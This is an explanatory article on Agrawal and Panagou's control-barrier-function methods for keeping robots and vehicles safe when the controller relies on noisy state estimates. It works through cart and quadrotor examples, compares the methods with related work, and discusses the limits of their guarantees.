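# Dimitra Panagou and Devansh Agrawal on keeping a system safe when its state is only estimated

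## Why can a safe controller fail when it must rely on an estimate?

A controller turns information about how a robot or vehicle is moving into commands for its motors. For some machines, engineers can prove that the controller will never let the machine hit an obstacle or cross a forbidden line. Most of these proofs assume that the controller receives the machine's exact position and velocity. In practice it receives an estimate, which software computes from noisy sensors that often measure only some of what the controller needs. The proof then no longer applies, and the machine can crash.

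Dimitra Panagou and Devansh Agrawal worked on this gap at the University of Michigan. Panagou, an associate professor of robotics and of aerospace engineering, describes her research as planning, learning and control for safety-critical and time-critical problems "via provably correct solutions", with applications to vehicles in the air, in space, on the ground and at sea. Agrawal was her doctoral student from 2020 to 2025. In *Architectures for Safe Autonomy*, the thesis he defended in March 2025, he starts from the controller and works backwards to determine what the planning and perception software must provide for the controller's guarantee to hold.

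In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) set out to design the estimator and the controller together, so that a nonlinear system stays safe despite bounded disturbances and measurement errors. The paper appeared in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* and at the 2022 Conference on Decision and Control.

### The barrier condition and the safety filter

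The state of a system, written x, is the list of quantities that fix how it will move next. For a cart on a track these are its position and its velocity. Agrawal and Panagou consider systems whose state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + g_d(x)d(t).

The input u is what the controller commands, such as a motor force. The term f(x) is how the state would change with no input, and g(x) is how the input affects that change. The last term is a disturbance d(t), such as wind, multiplied by its effect g_d(x). Sensors provide a measurement y = c(x) + c_d(x)v(t), where v(t) is the measurement error and c_d(x) is its effect. The function c(x) may cover only part of the state. Many sensors measure position but not velocity, for example, so velocity has to be worked out. An observer is an algorithm that does this by continuously computing a state estimate, x̂, from the measurements and a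 model of the system.

A function h(x) defines the safe set, which contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0, with h(x) = 0 on its edge. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Agrawal's thesis distinguishes states that are safe at a given instant from states in which a controller can keep the system safe. A robot about to hit a wall at high speed has not yet collided, but no input may be able to prevent the collision. The set that a controller can keep the system inside is therefore often smaller than the set of states that are safe at a given instant, and h has to describe the smaller set.

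A control barrier function (CBF) is an h for which, at every state in the set, some available input u satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part due to the system's own motion, and L_g h, the control gain term, gives how strongly and in which direction each input changes h. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so if it starts positive, it never reaches zero.

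In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2015), Xu, Tabuada and colleagues prove that any controller whose input satisfies this inequality makes the set forward invariant, provided the input does not change too abruptly with the state (Lipschitz continuity). Agrawal calls finding a valid h the fundamental challenge of the method, and limits on the input make it harder.

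Once an h is in hand, using it is cheap. A safety filter takes the input that some other controller wants, u_des, and finds the closest input that satisfies the inequality. This is a quadratic program, a small optimization that a computer can solve many times a second. When the input has no limits there is even a formula. Compute

ω = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_des + α(h(x)).

If ω is zero or more, the desired input from a pilot or path planner satisfies the barrier condition, and the filter leaves it unchanged. If ω is negative, the filter adds the smallest correction that brings ω back to zero.

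Every term in ω depends on x. Common practice is to design the filter as if x were available and then substitute x̂ for x.

### What safety means when there is only an estimate

Agrawal and Panagou define safety by the true state. An observer and a controller together make the system safe if, whenever the true state starts in one specified set and the estimate starts in another, the true state stays in the safe set for as long as the equations have a solution. The definition does not directly restrict the estimate after the start, so the estimate may leave the safe set as long as the true state stays inside. Keeping the estimate inside is not enough, because the true state may still leave. The difficulty is that the controller must keep the true state x(t) in the safe set using only the estimate x̂(t) and the measurements.

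Panagou and Agrawal also want a worst-case guarantee. They assume known upper limits on the size of the disturbance and the measurement error, but nothing about how either behaves within those limits. The system must stay safe for every disturbance the limits allow.

### A cart that overshoots

A cart on a track shows what goes wrong. The numbers below are invented for illustration, though the system and the form of h are ones that Agrawal and Panagou use in their own first simulation. The cart has position x1, velocity x2 and acceleration u, in meters and seconds, and it must not pass x1 = 2. Take

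h = −x2 + (2 − x1), with α(h) = h.

When h ≥ 0, the cart's speed toward the line is no greater than its distance from the line. If this stays true, a cart that starts short of the line never crosses it. The rate of change of h is −u − x2, so the barrier condition becomes u ≤ h − x2.

Suppose the cart is really at 1.94, moving at 0.06, while the observer puts it at 1.90 and standing still.

| | Position | Velocity | h | Largest u that the condition allows |
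|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Estimate | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The cart is on the edge of the set and has to brake. But the filter uses an estimate that is off by 4 centimeters in position and 6 centimeters per second in velocity, so it lets the cart accelerate at up to 0.10. At that acceleration, the true h starts at zero and falls at a rate of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so the cart leaves the set at once.

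Leaving the set is not yet a crash, and one might hope that a good observer would correct itself in time. It need not. Give the cart a perfect position sensor and no disturbances, and let the observer run a copy of the cart's equations, corrected continuously by the gap between the measured and the estimated position (multiplied by 3.5 for the position estimate and by 3 for the velocity estimate). Both errors then shrink as e^(−2t), so that after one second about 14% of each remains. Now suppose the desired input always pushes harder than the filter permits, so that the filter applies the largest acceleration it allows. Solving the equations gives a true margin of

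h(t) = −0.16(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)),

which is negative at every moment after the start. The cart crosses the line after about one second, gets nearly 2 centimeters past it, and then drifts back toward x1 = 2. If there is a wall at 2, the cart has hit it. With the true state in place of the estimate, the same filter under the same push holds h at exactly zero and the cart never crosses.

### Why two working parts can fail together

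The failure in this example occurs even though the observer converges to the true state, the filter is provably safe when it has that state, and there is no wind or sensor noise. Agrawal and Panagou make the general point that an observer and a controller designed independently may not keep a system safe, even without disturbances. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial Agrawal co-wrote on the work of Panagou's group, repeats this warning.

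The filter fails partly because it evaluates the right inequality at the wrong state, as the table shows. A less obvious reason is that the inequality limits how fast h would fall if the estimate moved as the cart does, but the estimate follows its own equation, dx̂/dt = p(x̂, y) + q(x̂, y)u, where p contains the observer's corrections. In the cart example, those corrections push the estimated position and velocity upward, which initially makes the estimated margin fall 0.26 per second faster. The filter's inequality omits this effect, and after about half a second the estimated h is negative, so the filter fails to keep even the estimate inside the set, let alone the cart.

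An engineer trained on linear systems may find this surprising. For those systems there is a well-known result, the separation principle, by which one can design a stabilizing controller and a converging observer separately, join them, and still have a stable system. The cart with its filter at the limit is linear, and the principle holds: the cart does settle at x1 = 2. But stability is about where the system ends up, and safety is about every moment on the way there. An error that dies out leaves the destination unchanged and can still cause a collision in the first second. (For nonlinear systems even stability can be lost when an estimate replaces the state, as Agrawal and Panagou note.)

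The sign of the error also matters. If the observer had estimated that the cart was farther forward and moving faster than it really was, the filter would have braked early, leaving some track unused but causing no harm. A guarantee that the error will eventually vanish doesn't determine its sign or limit its size in the meantime. The controller needs the observer to provide a bound on the error that holds now, and it must keep a safety margin large enough to cover that bound.

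Tuning the safety condition also changes the estimation problem. In *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) find that, for linear systems, the gains chosen in the barrier condition determine which combinations of the state the observer has to recover, and hence whether the available sensors can recover them at all. This result was new in September 2026 and was for linear systems, which suggests that much remains to be learned about designing the safety condition and the observer together.

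### What earlier methods assumed

Researchers had noticed the problem before 2022, but each of their solutions guaranteed safety only under a strong assumption. The measurement-robust CBFs that Dean, Taylor and colleagues proposed in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) need noiseless sensors and a measurement that is enough, in principle, to recover the whole state. The cart's position sensor doesn't meet the second requirement, because a single position reading doesn't reveal velocity.

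Others treated the errors as random. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) assumes Gaussian noise in both the motion and the measurements. He proves safety with probability 1 as long as the estimate stays within a given distance of the true state, and shows that an extended Kalman filter, a standard observer for noisy systems, can achieve this when the system is linear or the noise is small enough. But Gaussian noise has no largest value, so in general one can only say how likely the estimate is to stay that close. According to Agrawal and Panagou, later work extended this approach to a broader class of systems, with probabilistic guarantees over a finite time. They also mention methods that model the system as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for choosing actions when the state is hidden. These methods suit problems with a limited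 set of states and actions, but require much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

Agrawal and Panagou conclude from this survey that a deterministic guarantee, one without probabilities, "remains challenging". That is fair, but there was more earlier work than their account suggests. A paper from Panagou's own group, *Robust Control Barrier and Control Lyapunov Functions with Fixed-Time Convergence Guarantees* (2020), had already allowed for both an unknown additive disturbance and an imperfectly known state. Wang and Xu's *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (2021), which Agrawal and Panagou do not cite, is closer still. Wang and Xu take an observer whose error never exceeds a known bound M(t). If h changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then the true h is at least h(x̂) − L·M(t), and a controller that keeps this lower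 bound positive keeps the system safe. In the cart example, such a controller would have left a margin for the estimation error that caused the crash.

Their method is weakest in how it handles the estimate's own motion. They gather everything unknown about that motion into a single function of time, approximate the function by a short sum of sines and cosines, and adjust the weights while the system runs. The proof requires limits on those weights in advance, but the unknown function depends on the input, which the controller has not yet chosen, so it is not obvious how an engineer would find the limits. Their equations also omit disturbances and measurement noise. Agrawal and Panagou include both in their model, and they use the observer's equation directly instead of approximating what it leaves unknown.

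## How do the two designs guarantee safety?

Both designs in Agrawal and Panagou's paper start from the system described above, with known limits d̄ on the disturbance d(t) and v̄ on the measurement error v(t). The controller computes u from the time, the estimate and, in one design, the latest measurement.

The paper's Approach 1 keeps the estimate inside a smaller set, chosen so that the true state must then lie in the safe set. Its Approach 2 looks for a single input that is safe for every state the system might be in.

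### Approach 1: keeping the estimate in a smaller set

Approach 1 needs an input-to-state stable (ISS) observer, which comes with an error bound of the form

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̂(0)‖, t) + η(w̄),

where w̄ is the larger of d̄ and v̄. The β term is what remains of the initial error, and it fades to zero over time. The η term is the error that the disturbances can sustain indefinitely. If the initial error is at most δ, the right side becomes a known function of time that never increases:

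M(t) = β(δ, t) + η(w̄).

This bounds a distance between states, and the controller needs a bound on h. Agrawal and Panagou take the same step as Wang and Xu, using the Lipschitz constant γ_h, the most that h can change per unit of distance:

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − γ_h M(t).

So the true state is safe whenever h(x̂) ≥ γ_h M(t). The estimates that meet this condition form a smaller set inside the safe set, and this smaller set grows as M falls. Agrawal and Panagou differ from Wang and Xu in how they keep the estimate inside it.

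Write H(t, x̂) = h(x̂) − γ_h M(t) for the margin that is left after subtracting the worst possible error. Its rate of change is

dH/dt = L_p h(x̂, y) + L_q h(x̂, y)u − γ_h dM/dt,

where L_p h and L_q h play the roles of L_f h and L_g h but come from the observer's equation, dx̂/dt = p(x̂, y) + q(x̂, y)u. Requiring dH/dt ≥ −α(H), the usual barrier condition, gives the constraint on the input:

L_p h(x̂, y) + L_q h(x̂, y)u ≥ −α(h(x̂) − γ_h M(t)) + γ_h dM/dt.

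Theorem 1 states that if the initial error is at most δ and h(x̂(0)) ≥ γ_h M(0), then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies this constraint keeps the true state safe. This holds because H starts at zero or above, the constraint stops it from falling below zero, and H ≥ 0 implies h(x) ≥ 0.

The controller can evaluate every term in the constraint. The disturbances enter only through M. The measurement y is noisy, but the observer uses the same noisy y to update the estimate, so the controller knows exactly how the estimate moves even though it doesn't know exactly how the system moves. The constraint includes the observer corrections that the ordinary filter left out when the cart crashed.

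The constraint is useful only if some input can satisfy it. For this Agrawal and Panagou define an Observer-Robust CBF, a function h for which some α gives

sup over u of [L_p h(x̂, y) + L_q h(x̂, y)u] ≥ −α(h(x̂) − γ_h M(0))

for every estimate x̂ in the safe set and every measurement y that could arrive with it. The supremum is the best value that any allowed input can reach. The definition uses the initial bound M(0), while the constraint uses the current M(t) and its rate of change. Since M never increases, the right side of the constraint is never larger than the right side of the definition, and an h that passes the test with M(0) leaves a usable input at all later times. The test is demanding near the edge of the safe set. There h(x̂) − γ_h M(0) is negative, so some input has to be able to make h(x̂) rise.

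The controller is again a quadratic program with one linear constraint. When the inputs have no limits, its solution is the explicit formula for the ordinary safety filter, with L_p h, L_q h and the new right side replacing the old terms.

### How fast must the observer be?

A quickly shrinking M makes the constraint easier to satisfy, because dM/dt is then strongly negative. Suppose α is linear, α(r) = γ_α r. The terms containing M on the right side are γ_h(γ_α M + dM/dt), and if dM/dt ≤ −γ_α M their sum is zero or less. It is then enough to require

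L_p h(x̂, y) + L_q h(x̂, y)u ≥ −γ_α h(x̂),

in which neither M nor γ_h appears. Agrawal and Panagou relate this to an old rule of thumb, that an observer should converge faster than the controller it serves. They add that a safe input is then available "without explicit knowledge" of M or γ_h. That is true of the constraint, but the theorem still requires h(x̂(0)) ≥ γ_h M(0) at the start, and someone has to establish that M shrinks fast enough.

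The shortcut cannot stay valid forever under a persistent disturbance. If dM/dt ≤ −γ_α M held at all times, M would decay to zero at least as fast as e^(−γ_α t). But M never falls below η(w̄), which is positive when there are disturbances, so the inequality eventually fails. With γ_α = 1 and M(t) = 0.25e^(−2t) + 0.05, for instance, it fails after 0.8 seconds. From then on, the controller must use the full constraint, and the estimate must stay at least γ_h η(w̄) from the edge.

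### Approach 2: one input for every possible state

Some observers give a region that contains the true state but may grow as well as shrink. Agrawal and Panagou call these bounded-error observers. If the true state starts in a set D(x̂(0)), it is in the region, called the uncertainty set P(t, x̂), at every later time. An ISS observer is a special case whose uncertainty set is a ball of radius M(t). Other uncertainty sets can be boxes, ellipsoids or less regular shapes.

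Approach 2 applies the barrier condition to the system itself, so the disturbance d(t) now has to appear in it. Agrawal and Panagou use a Tunable Robust CBF, a function h for which, at every state in the safe set, some input satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ κ(h(x)) ‖L_{g_d} h(x)‖ d̄.

The product ‖L_{g_d} h(x)‖ d̄ is the maximum rate at which the disturbance could reduce h. The factor κ equals 1 at the edge of the safe set and does not increase deeper inside it. With κ(r) = 1, the controller allows for the full disturbance everywhere. With κ(r) = 2/(1 + e^r), another choice in the paper, the allowance drops to 54% of the full amount where h = 1 and to under 10% where h = 3. This makes the controller less cautious in the interior, where a brief fall in h does no harm.

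Theorem 2 requires the controller to choose an input that satisfies this inequality for every state in P(t, x̂). It also requires the whole initial uncertainty set to lie inside the safe set. The true state is in P(t, x̂), so the chosen input satisfies the inequality for it too. If the true state reaches the edge of the safe set, where h = 0 and κ = 1, the inequality gives dh/dt ≥ −α(0) = 0 even under the worst disturbance, so h cannot fall below zero.

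Finding such an input is harder than stating the requirement. There is one inequality for each state in the uncertainty set, so usually infinitely many, and although each has a solution by itself, they may have none in common. Agrawal and Panagou replace them all with one stricter inequality built from bounds. A function a(t, x̂) lies below the part that does not depend on the input:

a(t, x̂) ≤ L_f h(x) − κ(h(x)) ‖L_{g_d} h(x)‖ d̄ + α(h(x)) for every x in P(t, x̂).

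For each input u_i, two further functions b_i⁻ and b_i⁺ lie below and above the i-th component of L_g h over the same set. The effect of u_i on h is then at least the smaller of b_i⁻u_i and b_i⁺u_i. The controller in Theorem 3 solves

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a(t, x̂) + Σ_i min{b_i⁻u_i, b_i⁺u_i} ≥ 0.

Any solution satisfies the inequality for every state in the uncertainty set, so Theorem 2 applies. The theorem assumes that b_i⁻ and b_i⁺ have the same sign and that L_g h is never zero, so that it's clear which way to push each input to raise h.

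The minimum in the constraint is not linear, but a standard reformulation turns the problem into a quadratic program. It adds a variable k_i for each of the m inputs and requires k_i ≤ b_i⁻u_i, k_i ≤ b_i⁺u_i and a + Σ k_i ≥ 0. The program has 2m variables and 2m + 1 linear constraints. With no limits on the inputs, a solution always exists because moving some input far enough in the right direction satisfies the constraint. The optimal u is unique because the cost is strictly convex.

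Real motors have limits, and van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* that methods of this kind assume a barrier function for which a safe input always exists. They keep Agrawal and Panagou's definition of safety and add a backup controller that respects the limits. Their filter predicts the path the estimate would follow under the backup controller, surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, and checks that the tube stays safe and ends in a small region where the backup controller is known to work. The backup input is then always available as a last resort. Their model includes measurement noise but, unlike Agrawal and Panagou's, no disturbance on the motion.

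Obtaining the uncertainty set can also be circular. Engineers usually derive an observer's error bound by assuming that the state stays in some known region, but the controller has to keep it there, and the controller depends on the bound. Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) avoid this circularity in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, which uses Theorems 2 and 3 with a neural-network observer. Their control law confines the state to a larger region whatever error bound the filter assumes. They compute the bound on that region and then use it to keep the state in the smaller, safe one.

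### Why the controller must be Lipschitz

All three theorems require the input to be Lipschitz continuous in the estimate, meaning that a small change in the estimate changes the input by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The safety argument fails without this condition. The argument for Theorem 2 concerns only the edge of the safe set. If h cannot fall there, the system cannot leave the set. This step relies on Nagumo's theorem, which Agrawal presents in his thesis and which assumes that the equations have exactly one solution from each starting point.

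The system dx/dt = −√|x| with the safe set x ≥ 0 has zero velocity at the edge, x = 0, so the condition there holds. Yet two solutions start from x = 0. One stays at zero, and the other, x(t) = −t²/4, leaves the set immediately. A Lipschitz condition rules out this system because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Agrawal gives an example of a different failure, dx/dt = 1 + x². The state moves away from the edge and stays positive, but it follows tan(t) and becomes infinite in finite time. A Lipschitz constant that holds over the whole state space excludes this case too.

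For Approach 1, local Lipschitz continuity follows from the explicit formula. Xu and colleagues prove it for the ordinary filter by noting that sums, products and compositions of locally Lipschitz functions are locally Lipschitz. The same reasoning works here as long as L_q h, which appears in the denominator, is not zero.

Approach 2 needs more care. Agrawal and Panagou rely on a theorem about quadratic programs whose active constraints, those that hold with equality, are linearly independent. They argue that only one constraint in each pair can be active because b_i⁻ and b_i⁺ have the same sign, which leaves at most m + 1 active constraints. But when u_i = 0, both constraints in the pair become k_i ≤ 0, and both can be active. Ogri and colleagues repeat this error in their version of the proof. It has little effect on the result. If the gain bounds are nonzero, the active constraints remain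 independent unless a and every input are zero at once. With a single input, writing out the solution shows that it is Lipschitz there too, but with several inputs that case needs a separate argument.

### The cart under both designs

The cart from the previous section shows how much the two constraints can differ. As before, h = −x2 + (2 − x1) and α(h) = h, there are no disturbances, and the position sensor is perfect. The observer is now the Luenberger observer from Agrawal and Panagou's first simulation, which has the same form as the earlier one, with a parameter θ that sets how fast the error decays. This example uses illustrative values of θ = 1 and an initial error of at most 0.1.

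The paper's formulas then give a gain of 2 for both position and velocity, and M(t) = 0.262e^(−t). Since γ_h = √2, the initial margin γ_h M(0) is 0.370. At the start, h could be wrong by only 0.141, but the margin is much larger because M also allows for the error to grow later as position and velocity errors affect each other. The cart that crashed in the previous section had an estimated h of only 0.10, which is below the margin, so Theorem 1 would not have guaranteed its safety from that start.

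Suppose the estimated position is 1.5, the estimated velocity is 0.1, and the measured position is 1.55. Then h(x̂) = 0.4, which is just enough. The naive filter, which treats the estimate as the true state, allows u ≤ 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30.

Approach 1 includes the observer's corrections. The gap of 0.05 adds 0.1 to the rate of change of both estimates, so h(x̂) changes at a rate of −0.3 − u. The right side of the constraint is −(0.4 − 0.370) − 0.370 = −0.4, so u ≤ 0.10. The margin M cancels because dM/dt = −M, which is the borderline case in the remark about observer speed.

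For Approach 2 the uncertainty set is an ellipse, which the paper bounds in the simplest way, with a box. The box extends 0.162 either side of the estimated position and 0.229 either side of the estimated velocity. The part of the barrier condition without u is 2 − x1 − 2x2. Its smallest value over the box is −0.32, at the corner where position and velocity are both largest. Since L_g h = −1 everywhere, b⁻ and b⁺ are both −1, and the constraint is u ≤ −0.32, so the cart has to brake.

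The table also covers a sensor reading of 1.45 with the same estimate. The last row gives the limit a filter would compute from the true state, with a true velocity of 0.15 in both cases.

| Largest u allowed | Measured position 1.55 | Measured position 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive filter | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Approach 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Approach 2, box bound | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Exact limit at the true state | 0.15 | 0.25 |

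With a reading of 1.45, Approach 1 allows twice the exact limit, which is more than the naive filter allows. It is still safe because the theorem only requires the estimate to stay in the shrunken set, and the observer is about to move its position estimate back, which raises h(x̂). Approach 2 satisfies the barrier condition at the true state at every moment by construction, but Approach 1 does not have to.

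The naive filter can exceed the exact limit and still keep the cart in the safe set, as it does from the 1.55 start. But suppose the true state is 1.42 and 0.16, also within 0.1 of the estimate, and the desired input always pushes harder than the filter allows. Then, under the naive filter, the cart leaves the safe set after about 1.2 seconds and crosses the line after about 3, by roughly a centimeter. Under Approach 1 the same cart stays in the set, but at the tightest point, about 1.6 seconds in, the true h is only a tenth of the estimated one, so most of the large initial margin is necessary.

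A faster observer with θ = 2 makes the error bound decay twice as fast, but it also raises M(0) to 0.43 and the required initial margin to 0.60. The estimate in this example has h(x̂) = 0.4, so it would no longer qualify as a starting point.

Approach 2 looks far more cautious here, but much of the difference comes from its uncertainty set rather than its principle. Replacing the box with the exact ellipse would only raise the limit on u from −0.32 to −0.28. A bigger cause is that the ellipse, like M, allows from the start for errors that can only develop later. Mousavi and colleagues derive a tighter margin for linear systems. They bound the error only in the combination of states that appears in the barrier condition, and only in the direction that makes the system look safer than it is. They prove that no smaller margin is enough if only a limit on the initial error is known. For this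 cart and observer, their formula gives a starting margin of 0.22, compared with 0.62 for the box. This allows u to be as large as 0.08, close to the limit of 0.10 in Approach 1.

The ranking reverses in this example if the measured position is ahead of the estimate by more than 0.155e^(−t), making Approach 2 with the box the more permissive. This is just possible, because the initial error allows a gap of up to 0.162e^(−t). In their simulations, Agrawal and Panagou also found that either approach could be the less conservative, depending on the initial conditions and the observer's convergence rate, but they did not establish what determines which one is.

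## When do the guarantees hold, and what did the tests show?

Agrawal and Panagou tested their controllers in two simulations and on a real drone, each time against a naive filter that treats the estimate as the true state. The naive filter broke the safety limit in all three tests, while the new controllers never did.

### Two simulations

The simpler simulation uses the cart from the previous sections, which engineers call a double integrator, again with a perfect position sensor, no disturbances and no limits on the input. All the controllers start from the same state and use the same observer. The cart passes its position limit under the naive filter, but not under Approach 1 or Approach 2. Estimation error is the only thing that can go wrong, so the simulation isolates its effect well. But the cart is an easy case for Approach 2 because L_g h is −1 everywhere, so braking raises h whatever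 the true state is.

The harder simulation uses a planar quadrotor, a 1-kilogram drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six parts (two position coordinates, pitch, and their rates of change), and its inputs are thrust and torque. The drone must reach a target without hitting a circular obstacle. Unmodeled aerodynamic forces can accelerate it by up to 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity, and its measurements can be wrong by 5 centimeters in position and 5 degrees in pitch. The drone enters the obstacle with the naive filter but flies around it with Approach 2. Agrawal and Panagou report no test of Approach 1 on this vehicle.

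The uncertainty set in this simulation comes from a deterministic extended Kalman filter. An ordinary extended Kalman filter treats disturbances as random and works with their variances. The deterministic version needs only the limits d̄ and v̄, and it gives an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(x − x̂)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x̂) ≤ V(t).

The matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid and V sets its size. The designer chooses how fast V decays, but disturbances push it up, so V doesn't fall to zero. The ellipsoid is certain to contain the true state only if P stays between two positive limits at all times, which Agrawal and Panagou assume.

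### The flight

Panagou and Agrawal used a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, for the experiment. It had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a physical barrier at x = 0.5 meters. One controller computed the acceleration needed to follow the path, the safety filter corrected that acceleration, and the drone's own software turned the result into motor commands. The drone stayed clear of the barrier with Approach 2, but with the naive filter it slowed as it approached and still crashed.

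This is good evidence that ignoring estimation error can cause a real crash, but much weaker evidence for the worst-case guarantee. Agrawal and Panagou present only one trajectory per controller, so the results don't include a failure rate, and Agrawal's thesis illustrates the method with the same three tests. Besides its onboard motion sensors and barometer, the drone used a Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks a vehicle with cameras placed around the room and would not be available outdoors.

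The uncertainty set was not a strict bound either. The state estimate came from an ordinary extended Kalman filter, and Agrawal and Panagou assumed that the true state lay within its 99.8% confidence interval. Even if the noise model is right, the state is outside such an interval about one time in 500, and a filter running at 100 updates a second makes 500 updates in five seconds. Successive errors are correlated, so these excursions would come in clusters, but a long enough flight will contain some. An excursion need not cause a crash, but the theorem does not guarantee safety during one.

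Agrawal and Panagou also estimated the disturbance limit, using data recorded while the drone hovered. A drone turning near a wall may meet larger disturbances, and any lag in delivering the commanded acceleration adds to them.

### The sign condition

Theorem 3 requires each entry of L_g h to keep one sign across the uncertainty set. The planar quadrotor can violate this condition because its thrust pushes it sideways in proportion to the sine of its pitch. If the estimated pitch is 2 degrees and could be off by 5, the true pitch could be anywhere from -3 to 7 degrees, so more thrust could push the drone either toward an obstacle beside it or away from it.

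Approach 1 doesn't need this condition, because it evaluates the gain at the estimate, which the controller knows exactly. For Approach 2, Agrawal and Panagou write that in their "limited experience" the estimation error can be small enough for the condition to hold. They also write that they will try to relax the condition.

They also assume that L_g h is never zero in the safe set. Taken literally, this excludes every bounded safe set. A smooth h that is zero on the edge and positive inside must peak somewhere inside, where its slope is zero in every direction, so L_g h is zero there too. The peak is usually harmless, because h is far from zero there and the barrier condition has slack.

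The sign condition is sufficient for a safe input to exist, but it isn't always necessary. Recall the constraint in the program:

a + Σ_i min{b_i⁻u_i, b_i⁺u_i} ≥ 0.

Suppose a = −1, the gain of u_1 lies anywhere between −1 and 1, and the gain of u_2 lies between 1 and 2. The sign of the first gain is unknown, but the controller can still satisfy the constraint by setting u_1 = 0 and u_2 = 1. One input whose gain has a known sign is enough if that input has no limits. If the task calls for u_1 = 3, that input could contribute −3 to the constraint in the worst case, so u_2 has to rise to 4 to compensate.

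Even a single input whose gain changes sign can be safe. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give the example

dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h.

In one example, the estimate is 1 and the true state is between 0.95 and 1.05. L_g h is negative at one end of this range and positive at the other, so the sign condition fails. Bounding the two parts of the barrier condition separately rules out every input, because it combines the worst gain from one end with the worst drift from the other, though no single state has both. Tan and colleagues instead check the states one by one and find that u = 2 satisfies the condition at all of them. Solving the inequality shows that any input from about 0.48 to 2.47 also works.

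Tan and colleagues treat the two parts of the barrier condition jointly. Each possible state gives a pair, the gain L_g h and the remaining term L_f h + α(h), so the uncertainty set becomes a set of pairs. Because the barrier condition is linear in the pair, replacing this set with its convex hull rules out no additional inputs. If the hull is a polytope, finding the worst pair for a given input is a linear program. Tan and colleagues replace this program with its dual, a maximization with the same optimal value. The filter then only has to find nonnegative multipliers, one for each face of the polytope, that prove the input is safe for every pair. The full problem is again a quadratic program.

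How exact this is depends on the shape that encloses the pairs. In a double-integrator simulation, Tan and colleagues built a polytope from 16 directions, and the true state stayed safe at every error size they tried. Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust CBFs had no solution once the error exceeded 0.1. For a simulated Segway, Tan and colleagues instead fitted an ellipsoid to 1,000 sampled states, which is less rigorous because a sample can miss the worst case. Their model, unlike Agrawal and Panagou's, has no disturbance on the motion.

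### When no safe input exists

Better computation cannot find an input that doesn't exist. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, consider dx/dt = x + u with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The state drifts away from zero by itself and has to stay between −1 and 1. The barrier condition works out as

1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Suppose the estimate is zero and the true state is within E of it. At x = E the condition requires 2Eu ≤ 1 − 3E², and at x = −E it requires −2Eu ≤ 1 − 3E². Adding the two gives E² ≤ 1/3, so no input satisfies both once E exceeds 1/√3, about 0.58. Beyond that point, the input would have to push the state left if it is at E and right if it is at −E.

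That threshold depends on both the system and the choice of α. With α(h) = 10h, the same calculation gives 0.91. A simple controller, u = −x̂/(1 − E), keeps the state safe for any constant E below 1. When the true state is at 1, the estimate is at least 1 − E, so u is at most −1 and the state cannot move further out. The same holds at −1 by symmetry. This controller violates the barrier condition at some states well inside the safe set, where a violation is harmless.

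| Method, with the estimate at zero | Largest error bound E it can handle |
|---|---|
| Sign condition of Approach 2 | 0 |
| Starting condition of Approach 1 | 0.50 |
| Barrier condition at every possible state, α(h) = h | 0.58 |
| Barrier condition at every possible state, α(h) = 10h | 0.91 |
| u = −x̂/(1 − E) | anything below 1 |

The entry for Approach 1 follows from its margin, which is 2E because h can change by up to 2 per unit of distance within the safe set. Since h(0) = 1, the margin can't exceed 1, so E can be at most 0.5. An empty set of inputs therefore means that a particular h and α have failed, but another safe controller may still exist.

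### Drifting into a dead end

Nanayakkara and colleagues simulate a system that enters a region where no safe input exists. The system is a damped oscillator, dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = −x1 − x2 + u, which must stay outside an ellipse around the origin. The estimates of x1 and x2 can each be off by up to 0.5. The controller uses the method of Tan and colleagues, which finds a safe input whenever one exists. The system enters the region from several starting points, and the controller then cannot find a safe input. Each earlier input was safe when the controller chose it, but the method does not check whether a safe input will exist later. Tan and colleagues had already identified this as an open problem.

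Nanayakkara and colleagues add a second barrier that keeps the system where the sign of the gain is known. For the oscillator, L_g h = 2x2 − x1/2. They define h2 = L_g h − ε, with ε a small positive number, and require h2 ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0. The gain of the input on h2 is 2 everywhere, so its sign is always known. Both conditions then require a push in the same direction, and any large enough u satisfies both. If the gain on h2 also changed sign, they would add a third barrier, and so on, which is why they call the method recursive. In their simulation, with ε = 0.1 and random errors of up to 0.5, the trajectories avoid both the ellipse and the region without safe inputs.

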